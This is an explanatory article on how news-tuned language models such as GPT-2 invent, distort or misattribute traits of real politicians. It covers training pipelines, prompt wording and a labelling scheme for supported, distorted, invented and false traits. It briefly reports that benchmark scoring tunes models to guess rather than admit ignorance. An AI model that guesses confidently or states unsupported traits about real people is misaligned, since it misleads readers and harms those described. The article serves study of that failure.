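# How often news-trained language models invent traits of real public figures, and why it matters

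## What a machine-written characterisation is, and when a trait counts as invented

A characterisation is a short statement of what a named person is like, in character, conduct, standing or appearance. Journalists often write them, such as that a minister is combative or that a mayor is popular with younger voters. Language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, write them too. Some researchers train a model further on one news outlet's articles and then have it describe politicians, hoping to learn how that outlet portrays people. But the model will supply a trait whether or not any article reported it.

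*Characterizing Latent Perspectives of Media Houses Towards Public Figures* (Srivatsa and Srinivasa, 2023) used models trained on articles from four outlets to characterise public figures, and printed some of the results with the names removed. For one politician, the model trained on the first outlet's articles produced "an immature, perhaps anti-national, protestor", while the second outlet's model produced "a true patriot". Judging either phrase requires checking whether the outlet's articles portrayed the politician that way and, separately, whether the description is true of the politician. With a word like "immature", facts about the politician may not settle whether it is true.

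### How a model comes to produce a trait

The direct evidence on such models comes from this study and one other, *Zero-shot Entity and Tweet Characterization with Designed Conditional Prompts and Contexts* (2022), which trained a separate model for each of seven outlets. Both used GPT-2, an early large language model. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), describes a model trained on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word from all the words before it. During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make that word a little more probable.

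To use the model, a person types a prompt, which for GPT-2 is some text to continue, such as "The mayor is described as having characteristics of". The model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary of words and word-pieces. GPT-2 has 50,257 entries, according to *GPT-2*, the model's page on the hosting site Hugging Face. The software draws one entry, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, without opening any article. Because of the draw, the same prompt can end differently each time. For example, the first outlet's model also described the politician above as "an immature, perhaps naive, leader".

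Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not the loop that generates its text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as training a model on additional data after its initial training, either to adapt it to a task or to make it more useful in general. OpenAI, for example, fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, after which it could write reviews for a given star rating and product category. A news-tuned model, one fine-tuned on news articles, similarly shifts towards the words that its outlet tends to put near a politician's name. The earlier training still influences the output, and Hugging Face warns that the bias of the original GPT-2 affects every fine-tuned version. A trait may therefore come from the outlet's articles, from a web page in the original training text, or from how sentences about politicians usually continue, without any passage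 about that particular politician.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a partly mathematical explanation of why a model would supply a detail it has no basis for. It starts from the simpler task of sorting an even mix of valid statements and random errors into the two kinds. Any language model can do this sorting if we count as valid the statements to which it gives a high enough probability. The rate at which it generates errors is then at least twice the rate at which it sorts statements wrongly, apart from small corrections. This holds even if the training text contains no errors. For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, the result gives a minimum error rate. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has had only its initial training should be wrong on at least a fifth of birthdays.

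That floor does not carry over to character traits, which, unlike birthdays, follow patterns and can have more than one correct answer. The general pressure to invent probably does carry over, because news prose seldom continues "is described as having characteristics of" with an admission that nothing is known, and a model that imitates news prose well will seldom do so either. Kalai and colleagues add a second cause for later models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune a model to score well also tune it to guess.

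### Faithful, true, checkable

Made-up content of this kind is usually called hallucination, a word used both for text its source doesn't support and for text that is false. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) recount that researchers in machine translation first used it for output unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on summaries then applied it to anything the source did not support, true or not. More recently it has come to mean fluent text that is factually wrong, which is close to the definition Bengio and colleagues use. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" and, when a user asks where Holmes lives, answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the source,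 while someone who studies question-answering might not.

It is clearer to call text faithful when its source supports it, and true when it matches the facts. In an example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a summary that calls water odourless is true but unfaithful if the passage it summarises says that water has a smell.

This happens in news too. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 machine-written summaries of news articles. The articles supported 67.69% of the items. Another 15.54% were unsupported but correct, 14.83% were unsupported and either wrong or impossible to confirm, and 1.94% misused something that was in the article. In one summary, the model correctly expanded "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President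 Jean-Claude Juncker", although neither the title nor the first name appeared in the source.

So about half of the unsupported items were true. An earlier study, *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), found that over 90% of one model's hallucinations were erroneous. The two studies tested different models and also counted differently. The earlier study counted a summary as factual only if its checkers found evidence for all the information in it, while Cao and colleagues judged each item separately. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many unsupported traits are true, because a trait such as a politician's immaturity is not on record the way a commissioner's first name is.

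The opposite mismatch occurs when a statement is faithful to its source but false because the source is wrong. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recalls that Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary in its search results, cited an April Fool's satire about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. Satire arguably asserts nothing, so repeating it as fact is already unfaithful. Accurately repeating an ordinary reporting error is a clearer example.

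Some traits are hard to check against evidence. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, count a statement as factual if evidence can objectively show it to be true or false. "Under house arrest", a trait that one of the 2023 models gave a politician, easily meets this test because a court order or a police statement would settle it, but "arrogant" hardly does. Fact-checking procedures tend to drop words like "arrogant" at the outset. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), for example, instructs the program that extracts claims to leave out opinions, praise and value judgments. A checker who applied that rule unchanged to a news-tuned model would discard much of what it writes about people.

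However, words like "arrogant" describe people as well as judge them, which is why philosophers call them thick concepts. Interrupting colleagues and refusing advice count as evidence of arrogance, though two fair-minded people can agree that someone did both and still disagree about whether that person is arrogant.

Another way round the problem is to check who made the claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) treats an attribution, the words that tell a reader who made a claim, as a checkable fact about speech, even where the claim itself is speculation. For example, a reader can check whether an opponent called a politician arrogant, even though it may never be possible to settle whether he is. This makes the wording of the 2023 prompts awkward, because a reader who sees "is described as immature" will assume that somebody described the politician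 that way. The study used the phrase to elicit a description, not to report anyone's words.

Removing the context of a statement can also make a fact-check go wrong. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulation. If this is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker may find that he opposes regulation of healthcare and mark the claim false. Characterisations are especially prone to this problem because they turn what someone did on one occasion into a general description of that person.

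### Four labels for a trait

Suppose a newspaper has run only one article about an imaginary mayor, Ada Venn, and it contains these lines: "Known at city hall for quick decisions, Venn, a former nurse, closed the river bridge before the engineers had reported. Her election rival called her a bully." The article is the reference text, meaning the text a checker compares the model's output against.

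| Label | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supported trait | A passage about the person in the reference text states or implies it | "Venn is decisive" |
| Distorted trait | It goes back to a real passage but changes its meaning, speaker, certainty or subject | "Venn is a bully", without the rival |
| Invented trait | No passage about the person in the reference text gives any basis for it | "Venn speaks fluent Portuguese" |
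| False trait | It is checkable and the public record contradicts it, whatever the reference text contains | "Venn is a former nurse", if employment records show that she never was |

A trait is labelled supported, distorted or invented according to how it relates to the articles, and it takes only one of these labels. A trait with any of the three labels can also be false, meaning that it is untrue of the real person. Venn's nursing career is both supported and false, because the newspaper made a mistake and the model repeated it. Her Portuguese may be excellent, but the trait is still invented because nothing in the article leads to it. Even if the model guessed correctly, the trait doesn't show how the newspaper portrays her.

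Invention needs its own label because the broader definitions can miss it. Liu and colleagues propose that evaluators first choose a reference, such as a source document or a database, then mark each claim as true, false or unknown against it, and count only false claims as hallucinations. With the Venn article as the reference, the claim about her Portuguese is unknown, so it does not count as a hallucination. It would be false only if the evaluator also treated the article as complete, so that anything it omits is untrue, but no newspaper's coverage of a person is complete in that sense.

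The distorted label has good precedents in work on summaries. *TofuEval* (2024) treats stating opinion as fact and changing a sentence's meaning through loose paraphrase as two separate errors, and distinguishes both from adding information that is not in the source. For *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had people annotate 192 machine-written summaries of conversations, and the annotators found that 20.8% presented a speaker's claim as fact. Their category of changed meaning includes questions turned into statements. The house-arrest trait looks like an example, because the sentence that Srivatsa and Srinivasa matched to it in the outlet's coverage was a question about whether the politician was under house arrest. A trait moved from one person to another also counts as distorted, provided the checker can point to the passage it came from.

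The borders between the table's categories are not always clear. Venn closed a bridge before the engineers had reported, and the article arguably implies that she is either bold or reckless. Both words fit what she did, but one is praise and the other is criticism. A strict checker could insist on entailment, meaning that the trait must be true if the article is true, and would then reject both words. That standard is clear, but it leaves few traits supported beyond those the journalist spelled out. A looser standard accepts more traits and produces more disputes. Bao and colleagues, whose annotators were mostly specialists in hallucination, found agreement of 0.748 (on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) on separating clearly faithful summaries from clearly bad ones. Agreement fell to 0.58 once they added a category for questionable cases. They had deliberately chosen hard examples,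 so everyday material should be easier to judge, though character traits may well be harder than most.

### Two uses for the same sentence

How much an invented trait matters depends on how the sentence is used. Srivatsa and Srinivasa wanted to study news outlets. They describe characterisation as subjective and say it reveals the describer's biases, whereas summarising should be objective and verifiable. A researcher studying outlets compares many generated sentences to find a pattern, such as one outlet's model using words of weakness where another's uses words of strength. A few loose or even silly traits do little damage in such a study, as long as the pattern comes from the coverage and nobody presents a single sentence as a fact about the politician.

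Someone who uses a model to draft or summarise news has no such leeway, because each sentence is published as a statement about a real person. Ramnath and colleagues draw a similar line for their own material. They accept presenting a speaker's words as fact when the stakes are low, but consider it a problem when the stakes are high, as in a conversation between a bank and its client. In a news report, an invented trait is a fault even if it happens to be true, because the reporter has no source for it. A supported trait may still repeat someone else's mistake. OpenAI ruled out this use of GPT-2 from the start. In its model card, which Hugging Face quotes, OpenAI declines to support any use that requires the text to be true, because such models "do not distinguish fact from fiction".

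## How a news-tuned model is built and asked to describe someone

Both GPT-2 studies start by collecting one outlet's articles and end by giving a model the opening words of a sentence about a politician. Between these steps, the 2022 study, *Zero-shot Entity and Tweet Characterization with Designed Conditional Prompts and Contexts*, fine-tuned the model once. In the 2023 study, Srivatsa and Srinivasa also replaced pronouns with names, rewrote what people did as descriptions of them, and trained the model a second time on those descriptions. Errors can enter at every step, and someone who sees only the finished sentence cannot tell which step introduced them.

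### Collecting the articles

Both teams took web addresses from GDELT, a database that records broadcast, print and web news from around the world, and downloaded the text of each page. In 2023 this produced 27,044 to 53,024 articles for each of four outlets, published between 2015 and 2021. The seven collections from 2022 each contained 18,012 to 95,676 articles.

Article length varied widely between collections. One of the 2022 outlets had 26,064 articles in 25 megabytes, or roughly 160 words per article, while another averaged about seven times as much. The short texts may be news briefs, or pages that were only partly downloaded. The 2022 team also removed articles with passages in local languages, which could reduce coverage of a politician who seldom speaks English in public. Stray hashtags and emoji remained in the text.

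Neither study describes separating news reports from opinion columns, so a columnist's insult may have counted as much as the newspaper's own reporting. Pooling several years of coverage is also a problem, because a single model then describes a politician who was a minister in 2016 and an opposition leader in 2021.

### Putting the names back

Journalists usually give a person's full name once and then switch to a surname or a pronoun. A model learning which words go with which name learns little from a sentence that begins "She". Srivatsa and Srinivasa therefore used a program to work out which words in each article referred to the same person, and replaced the pronouns with the name. They then replaced each first name or surname that appeared alone with the matching full name from earlier in the article. In the article about Ada Venn, the imaginary mayor, the last line would become "Ada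 Venn's election rival called Ada Venn a bully."

Suppose the newspaper's next article says, "Venn met the union leader, Rosa Lind, on Monday. She later apologised for shouting at staff." The program has to guess who "she" is. If Lind shouted and the program picks Venn, the training text will contain "Ada Venn later apologised for shouting at staff", with nothing to mark it as a guess. Every later step treats that sentence as the newspaper's own. A checker who compares the model's output with the processed text, as Srivatsa and Srinivasa did, will find full support for describing the mayor as bad-tempered, and will miss the mistake unless they also read the original article.

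The program Srivatsa and Srinivasa used combines the results of two older ones and has three settings. The strict setting accepts a group of mentions only if both older programs found exactly the same group, and the partial setting accepts the individual mentions on which both agree. Srivatsa and Srinivasa chose the loosest setting, called fuzzy, which also accepts mentions that merely overlap. This should replace more pronouns, and presumably gets more of them wrong. NeuroSYS, which makes the program, describes some repairs to known faults. One is to ignore any group of mentions that contains no noun phrase, which helps the program avoid replacing one pronoun with another but doesn't help it choose between Venn and Lind. Srivatsa and Srinivasa give no error rate for this step.

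Surnames carry a similar risk. An article about a mother and daughter who both hold office offers two candidates for every bare surname.

### The first round of training

Both studies used the version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters, another name for a model's weights. Srivatsa and Srinivasa settled on that size because their computer could not handle a larger one. While a model trains, the software tracks a number called the loss:

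L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here T is the number of tokens (words and word-pieces) in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, given all the tokens before it. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and it adds more the lower its probability. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) uses the same average to calculate perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Raising e to the power of −L turns the loss back into a typical probability per token.

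Srivatsa and Srinivasa stopped the first round at a loss of about 0.6, where it had levelled off for all four outlets. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 55%, which is very high for news prose. Ishihara and Takahashi (2024), in *Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models*, trained a smaller GPT-2 on articles from Nikkei, a Japanese business newspaper. Their loss never fell below 3.30, which corresponds to a probability of about 4% for the correct token.

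The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Ishihara and Takahashi worked in Japanese and measured the loss on a separate validation set, where it is normally higher than on the training text. Even so, a gap this wide suggests that the 2023 models had memorized many passages nearly verbatim. Srivatsa and Srinivasa do not report the loss on articles kept out of training, which would have helped to test this.

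### Turning acts into descriptions

News articles seldom contain sentences of the form "X is described as", so Srivatsa and Srinivasa generated them from the articles' text. A program split the articles' sentences into clauses, each with a subject and a verb. The team kept only people who appeared in more than 500 sentences, which left between 69 and 140 people per outlet. The program then joined the person's name, "is described as", the verb in its -ing form and the rest of the clause. This produced between 25,075 and 104,027 sentences per outlet.

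The line about the bridge, "Ada Venn closed the river bridge before the engineers had reported", becomes "Ada Venn is described as closing the river bridge before the engineers had reported." This turns a report of an act into a report that somebody described her. Nobody did, but the passive "is described" avoids having to name anyone. The study's own training sentences are built the same way. One politician "is described as coming in her uniform", and another is described as saying that he will help the authorities contain a disease. Neither the arrival nor the promise reveals much about character.

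About 39% of the rewritten sentences across the four outlets came from clauses that were already descriptions, with a subject, a verb and a complement, as in "Venn is decisive". About another third came from clauses with a direct object, such as "Venn closed the bridge". Srivatsa and Srinivasa wanted both kinds because they count anything a person said or did, and any event connected with that person, as material for a characterisation.

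News outlets portray people by choosing which of their acts to report. A newspaper that covers every row a mayor gets into, for example, gives its readers an impression of what she is like. The model learns that an act, a promise or a rumour can follow "is described as", but it doesn't learn to infer what a person is like from their acts.

Splitting sentences can also remove the attribution. In one sentence from the 2023 collection, a rebel politician says that a leader was popular. The words about the leader form a complete clause, and if the program extracts them, the leader "is described as being a popular leader", with no mention of who said so. The rival's remark about Venn could lose its attribution in the same way.

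Changing the verb can also change a sentence's meaning. The team first reduced each verb to its dictionary form, which has no tense and leaves out helpers such as "may". "Venn may resign" could then become "Ada Venn is described as resigning", unless the program kept the "may". Srivatsa and Srinivasa say they joined the parts grammatically, but they don't say how they handled "may", "not" or questions.

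### The second round, and the ten people left out

The team then trained each outlet's model again, this time on the rewritten sentences, and stopped once the loss was below 0.1. At that point the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of over 90%. This was partly because the words "is described as" appear in every sentence and are easy to predict. The names and endings are harder to predict, so the model must have been close to reciting many of them.

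The second round of training in the 2023 study consisted entirely of the rewritten sentences, and an experiment with invented events suggests this is a poor way to teach facts. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had a language model write news articles, blog posts and other documents about events that never happened, so that any knowledge of them had to come from the new training. They kept these documents to 5% of the training mix. At 50% and 100%, the models seemed to memorise the wording without ever being able to apply what they had learned to new text. They also found that training on terse lists of facts improved the models' answers least, and the rewritten sentences look more like those lists than like articles.

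Their models were newer than GPT-2, and fine-tuning does not always cause heavy memorisation. After Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 1.4 billion parameters on a million short sequences in a single pass, it could recite 0.015% of the ordinary web text and 4.6% of the emails. They attributed memorisation of emails and chat logs largely to duplicated and templated text. The 2023 procedure put all the training text into one template, and the very low loss suggests that the model went through that text many times.

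Models tend to copy more when they make more passes through their training data. Ishihara and Takahashi gave their models the openings of 1,000 Nikkei articles and compared the continuations with the real ones. The longest exact match at the start of a continuation was 25 characters after one pass through the archive and 48 after fifteen. Stopping training earlier only partly prevents this. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports high rates of memorisation in the first few passes, before developers would normally stop training.

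For each outlet, Srivatsa and Srinivasa removed the sentences about ten people from the second round and tested the model on those ten, so that it could not repeat a rewritten sentence about any of them. The ten still appeared in the first-round articles, because otherwise the model would have had no coverage of them to draw on. The test therefore shows how the model describes people covered in the first round, using a sentence form it learned from descriptions of other people. However, nothing in the procedure stops a model that has memorised thousands of endings to "is described as" from attaching one of those traits to the wrong name.

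### Choosing the words of the prompt

Srivatsa and Srinivasa first tried prompting with a person's name followed by "is described as". They found the results unconvincing, so they made four longer prompts by adding "being", "having characteristics", "performing" or "stating" to the end. Trying out prompts is normal when building a tool, but the published examples come from wordings the team chose after seeing what the first one produced.

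For each person, the researchers had the model write at most as many sentences as they had held back. They limited each output to a length of 30, presumably counted in tokens, and kept only its first sentence. This gave between 177 and 11,222 different sentences, depending on the outlet and the prompt. English news often identifies the speaker at the end of a sentence, as in "Venn is a bully, her rival said", and a short length limit can cut that off.

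The 2022 study shows how much the prompt matters. It gave each outlet's model eight prompts about each of ten prominent people and kept ten outputs per prompt, 5,600 in all. A program then labelled each output positive or negative.

| Words after the person's name | Positive outputs | Outputs discarded |
|---|---|---|
| is regarded as a | 97.57% | 60 |
| is known as | 97.00% | 189 |
| is called the | 97.00% | 349 |
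| can be inferred as a | 95.71% | 126 |
| is a very | 95.14% | 89 |
| can be described as a | 94.71% | 93 |
| probably is a | 84.29% | 141 |
| lacks | 46.43% | 287 |

The people and the models were the same in every row. Replacing "is a very" with "lacks" cut the share of positive outputs by about half, and even using "probably" lowered it by about eleven points. Changing the outlet had much less effect. For the same person and set of prompts, the positive share differed between outlets by at most ten points, and each outlet's share was based on only 80 outputs. Comparing two outlets' models with a different prompt for each would therefore mostly measure the effect of the prompts.

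The labelling program rated nearly half of the things people "lack" as positive, which is a little odd. Some may have been compliments, such as lacking fear, but the program may also have mislabelled some.

The grammar of a prompt partly determines how often the model produces an adjective. An adjective almost has to follow "is a very", and 548 of the 700 outputs for that prompt contained one, compared with 349 for "is called the".

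The last column of the table counts the 1,334 outputs, roughly one in five of the total, that the team discarded because they were not clear English. The study's results therefore describe only the outputs the team kept, and the number kept varied a good deal between prompts.

Using the same prompt for every model avoids part of this problem. In *Tracing Political Positioning*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Congleton (2022) fine-tuned a Dutch version of GPT-2 separately on four newspapers, gave each model the Dutch for "X is known for", and compared how positive the answers were. The wording can still push all the answers in one direction, but it cannot explain a difference between two newspapers' models.

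The thesis also shows that a model can imitate the way news articles cite sources without having a source. Given the opening "Abortion in the Netherlands", the model trained on *de Volkskrant* wrote that abortion was banned there and that the health ministry had announced this on Tuesday. Abortion is not banned in the Netherlands. News articles often report what a ministry announced and on which day, so a model that imitates them will invent attributions as readily as traits.

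### What newsrooms do with such models now

Fine-tuning is still common, often on far larger models than the GPT-2 in these studies. Borkar and colleagues worked with models of up to 14 billion parameters, about forty times its size. But in the documented cases, news organisations that adapt a model to their own archive give it a text to work from rather than asking it to describe people from memory.

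The BBC is the clearest case. Its head of AI research told Fortune (2024) that her team had long been fine-tuning an openly available model on the corporation's own data. The BBC told the broadcasters' association EBU (2025) that its language model reflects its style and standards. In June 2025 it announced a public trial of Style Assist, which rewrites reports from the Local Democracy Reporting Service, a BBC-funded scheme in which local news organisations cover local affairs. According to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025), a model trained by the BBC puts each report into house style, and a senior journalist checks the result before publication. The first trials were in Wales and the east of England. Doing the same job by hand can take about 30 minutes, according to The Media Online (2026), which lists Style Assist among the BBC's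 main AI tools.

In the GPT-2 studies, the archive supplied both the style and whatever information the model had about the person. At the BBC, the training supplies the style, and the facts are supposed to come from the report being rewritten. An editor can therefore check a trait in the rewritten story against that one report, whereas a trait from a GPT-2 model might come from any of some 50,000 articles or from none. The BBC model can still add something that isn't in the report, which is why the journalist's check matters.

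Nikkei has used its archive in a similar way. Ishihara, Murata and colleagues (2024) trained models on Japanese financial news to write headlines and three-line summaries in a particular style, and these models, too, are given an article to work from. In December 2025, Business Insider began a pilot with what its editor-in-chief called a custom GPT "trained" to use only a piece of news and selected stories from the archive (memo printed in Roush, 2025, *Business Insider launching AI pilot for "quick news stories"*). Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with instructions and files, so this "training" probably didn't change the model's weights. An editor edits each story. The New York Times, by contrast, allows AI for jobs such as brainstorming headlines but not for writing articles, according to TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI*.

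Nikkei's chatbot for subscribers, Ask! NIKKEI, comes closest to the situation in the GPT-2 studies because readers can ask it anything, including what a chief executive is like. According to the Reuters Institute's *What Nikkei learnt from building its own Japanese AI chatbot*, the software searches Nikkei's articles, puts the relevant ones into the prompt and instructs a general-purpose model to use no other knowledge. If the search finds nothing, the chatbot gives no answer, which was never an option in the GPT-2 procedures. The choice of articles still affects how the chatbot can describe a person. Nikkei excluded its interviews because its lawyers thought the interviewees shared the copyright, so the chatbot lacks many of the pieces in which people speak for themselves at length.

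## How a description departs from the reporting

A news-tuned model writes without access to the articles it was trained on, and its description of a politician can differ from them in several ways. Srivatsa and Srinivasa printed about thirty of their models' sentences, each beside the closest sentence a program could find in the same outlet's text, with letters in place of names. Six of the pairs show the main kinds of difference.

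| What changed | The model's description | Closest sentence in the outlet's text |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's insult became a trait | B is "threatening, stoking violence" | A prominent leader had likened B to a terrorist |
| The person's own boast became a fact | K can "bring people on the path of development" | K claimed that "we" could take ordinary people forward through better economic management |
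| A question became a statement | H is "under house arrest" | Does this mean H is under house arrest? |
| A forecast became a quality | A has characteristics that can lead to forming the state's government | Sources tip A as the next leader of the state's elected members |
| A single act became a disposition | G is "very quick in taking the decision" | G was the first politician from the ruler's family to react to a step |
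| Make-up became beauty | F is "an extremely beautiful face" | Smoky eyes and nude lips suited F's look |

For the right-hand column, the program turned each sentence into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and picked the article sentence whose vector pointed most nearly the same way as that of the model's sentence. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so a score of 1 means that they point in the same direction. The trait may not have come from the closest sentence, since some other article may have called G decisive outright.

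Srivatsa and Srinivasa listed every one of these pairs as a true positive, their term for a success. Their rule required only that both sentences concern the same person and score at least 0.6. Two sentences on the same subject often score well even when they say different things about it, so a question about house arrest can match a statement that someone is under house arrest.

Some of the models' descriptions match the reporting. One outlet reported that J had "emerged as a matured leader", and the model trained on its news called J mature. Another outlet called S an avid user of social media, and its model described S as active on social media.

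In the table's first two rows, the model repeats the content of a remark but leaves out who said it. This is worse for B. The article was about B's comments after the insult, but the model's sentence contains only a version of the insult, which a reader would take for the outlet's own view. K's case is milder, although the model also turned something "we" could do into something K could do.

Other descriptions leave out uncertainty that was in the article. One model described person H as unwell, when the speaker in the article had only heard so. It also called person I "the new Chief of State", when someone had said that people wanted person I to have the job. If person I did not hold that office, which is easy to check, the description is false as well as distorted.

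In the list, the model often generalises from one occasion. P once came in uniform, and the model wrote that she had "a habit" of wearing uniforms. U told reporters, "I do not waste my time on what he says", about one man, and the model described U as in no mood to waste time. Careful journalists also generalise about people, but from several occasions that they can name.

The model can also soften criticism into something close to praise. One article presented D as the personification of authoritarianism, and the model's matching sentence describes her as having "a strong personality". Both phrases could describe the same conduct, but a reader would draw opposite conclusions from them about what the outlet thought of her.

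### Traits that belong to someone else, or to nobody

A description can attribute one person's trait to someone else. The scoring in the 2023 study gives a rough idea of how often this might happen. For the prompt ending in "having characteristics", the closest article sentence was about someone else in about 6% to 32% of the cases with a close match, depending on the outlet. For the prompt ending in "performing", the share reached 60% at one outlet. Many of these cases will not be misattributions, since a phrase like "a strong regional leader" fits dozens of politicians. The figures also exclude misattributions that happened earlier, when the pronoun-replacing program put the wrong name into the training text.

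Other traits have no visible source. One model described Q as "a successful orator", but the closest sentence says only that Q made a comment in his personal capacity. That doesn't show whether he speaks well, so the model invented the trait unless it came from another article.

A single sentence can contain both distortion and invention. A woman told one outlet that the actor M had supported her as a friend. The model wrote that M had developed friendships that helped *him* through difficult times, which reverses who helped whom. In the same sentence, it added that he showed honesty and integrity in his work as an actor, which was invented. A checker who gives the whole sentence one label will get part of it wrong.

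*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from summarising. In the source text, police investigate Philips after it has sold more than 250,000 units on Amazon, and then let it carry on. In the summary, police investigate Amazon and order it to close, and the sales are called a record. A check of names alone would catch the wrong company but miss "record", which, like most words for traits, is not a name.

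Estimates of how often models distort facts and how often they invent them depend on who labels the errors, even for summaries. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, combined human judgments from several earlier studies of news summaries. They separated errors that misrepresent something in the article from errors that add something absent from it. Additions made up about half of the errors in one collection of articles and about 70% in another, where the summaries strayed further from the article's wording. But two of the earlier teams had labelled the same summaries and reached very different proportions. Unlike the models in those studies, a news-tuned model has no article to work from, which probably makes additions more likely, though neither GPT-2 study counted them.

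### Why the speaker goes missing

A description can depart from the reporting partly because of how the training text is prepared. Splitting an article into clauses, as Srivatsa and Srinivasa did for their "is described as" sentences, can remove attributions such as "her rival said" before training starts. However, keeping those attributions may not be enough to make the model's description match the reporting.

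In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and the models came to treat the claim as true. A fact-check has to repeat a smear to deny it, so a model trained on a news archive might learn the smear from the fact-check. Older models had a related weakness. Srivatsa and Srinivasa cite 2020 work by Kassner and Schütze, who added negations to statements that models had to complete and found that the completions did not change as they should have.

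Models can also mishandle claims that a text neither accepts nor denies. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) tests whether models will confirm that a user holds a belief the user has just stated. When the belief was false, the models tended to judge the claim itself and override the user's statement that they believed it. They did better when the prompt included a single instruction about the task, so they already had the ability to do it.

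These experiments tested factual claims, mostly in much newer models, so they don't prove why B's insult became a trait. They do suggest that a claim influences a model more than the words around it do, including words that attribute, deny or doubt the claim.

### A prompt that presupposes a trait

A prompt such as "Venn is described as having characteristics of" has no natural ending that means "the newspaper never said". The model has to add a word, and nearly every word that fits is a trait. Prompt wording is the only cause discussed here that the GPT-2 studies varied and measured. Their clearest result came from switching "is a very" to "lacks", which halved the share of positive outputs. A smaller test in *Zero-shot Entity and Tweet Characterization with Designed Conditional Prompts and Contexts* also suggests that the demand for a trait comes from the prompt. The team gave only a politician's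 name to models trained on tweets, and according to the two experts who read the results, the continuations were random and did not characterise anybody.

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors come from fitting a model to the patterns of language and would appear however one phrased the prompt, even though they accept that an opening such as "Adam Kalai was born on" seems to force a model to supply a date. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a large model openly available in 2025, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

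A leading prompt makes it almost certain that the model will name a trait. An open prompt makes "I don't know" a possible answer, but not a likely one. Even that possibility is doubtful with GPT-2, which continues text and wasn't trained to follow instructions, so adding "if known" to the prompt would only give it a few more words to continue.

### People with little coverage

If the articles contain little about a person, a model can still produce a fluent description based on what is typical of the person's job or surroundings. The best evidence comes from job titles. In *Factual or Contextual?*, Goyal, Nenkova and Daumé (2023) used articles from CNN, the Daily Mail and the New York Times in which the journalist had added a short description to someone's name. They hid the description and trained several small models to supply it.

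The aim was to separate false descriptions from true ones that don't fit the article. In an article about the Sochi Winter Olympics, a model described Thomas Bach as chairman of the Russian Olympic Committee. This was false, since he was president of the International Olympic Committee, but it fit the Russian setting. In an article about an event whose opening scene was named after a line by William Blake, a model described Blake as an English painter. This was true, but "poet" would have fit the article better.

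In one version of the test, the model chose between four descriptions. One was the journalist's own. Another came from a different article about the same person, so it was meant to be true but out of place. The third described someone else in the article, so it suited the story but was false of this person. The last described a person from an unrelated article. Goyal and colleagues then compared well-known people with lesser-known ones. They counted a person as well known if news summaries always named them without explaining who they were. This rule agreed reasonably well with a survey about 200 people, with 79% precision and 64% recall.

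The models ranked the false but fitting description above the true but misplaced one for lesser-known people, and did the reverse for well-known people. The same pattern appeared when the models wrote descriptions freely, although the difference was not statistically significant on one of three measures. Some of the tests were small, and one included only 22 lesser-known people's descriptions.

In one error, the model gave one person's title to another. The article covered a quarrel between the White House and Darrell Issa, the Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee. The model labelled Issa "White House spokesman", a title that evidently belonged to Jay Carney, whom Issa had accused of lying.

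Transfer can easily occur in the answer key too. The test counts "former Congressman" as a true description of Andrew Young, an aide to the politician John Edwards, but the former congressman is a different Andrew Young. Goyal and colleagues had matched people across articles by full name, which confused the two men.

The finding matters because a false description that suits the story is hard to spot, and few readers know enough about an obscure person to object. However, the experiment tested offices and occupations, with the article available. Applying the finding to character traits written from memory is an inference, and the GPT-2 studies can't confirm it. Srivatsa and Srinivasa kept only people with more than 500 sentences of coverage, and the 2022 team chose ten of the most prominent people. Neither studied people with little coverage, such as a councillor mentioned twice, for whom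 the results would probably be worse.

A lack of overall coverage therefore does not explain the distortions in the table. A lack of coverage of a person's temperament may still contribute, since 500 sentences about someone's votes, visits and court dates may never mention it.

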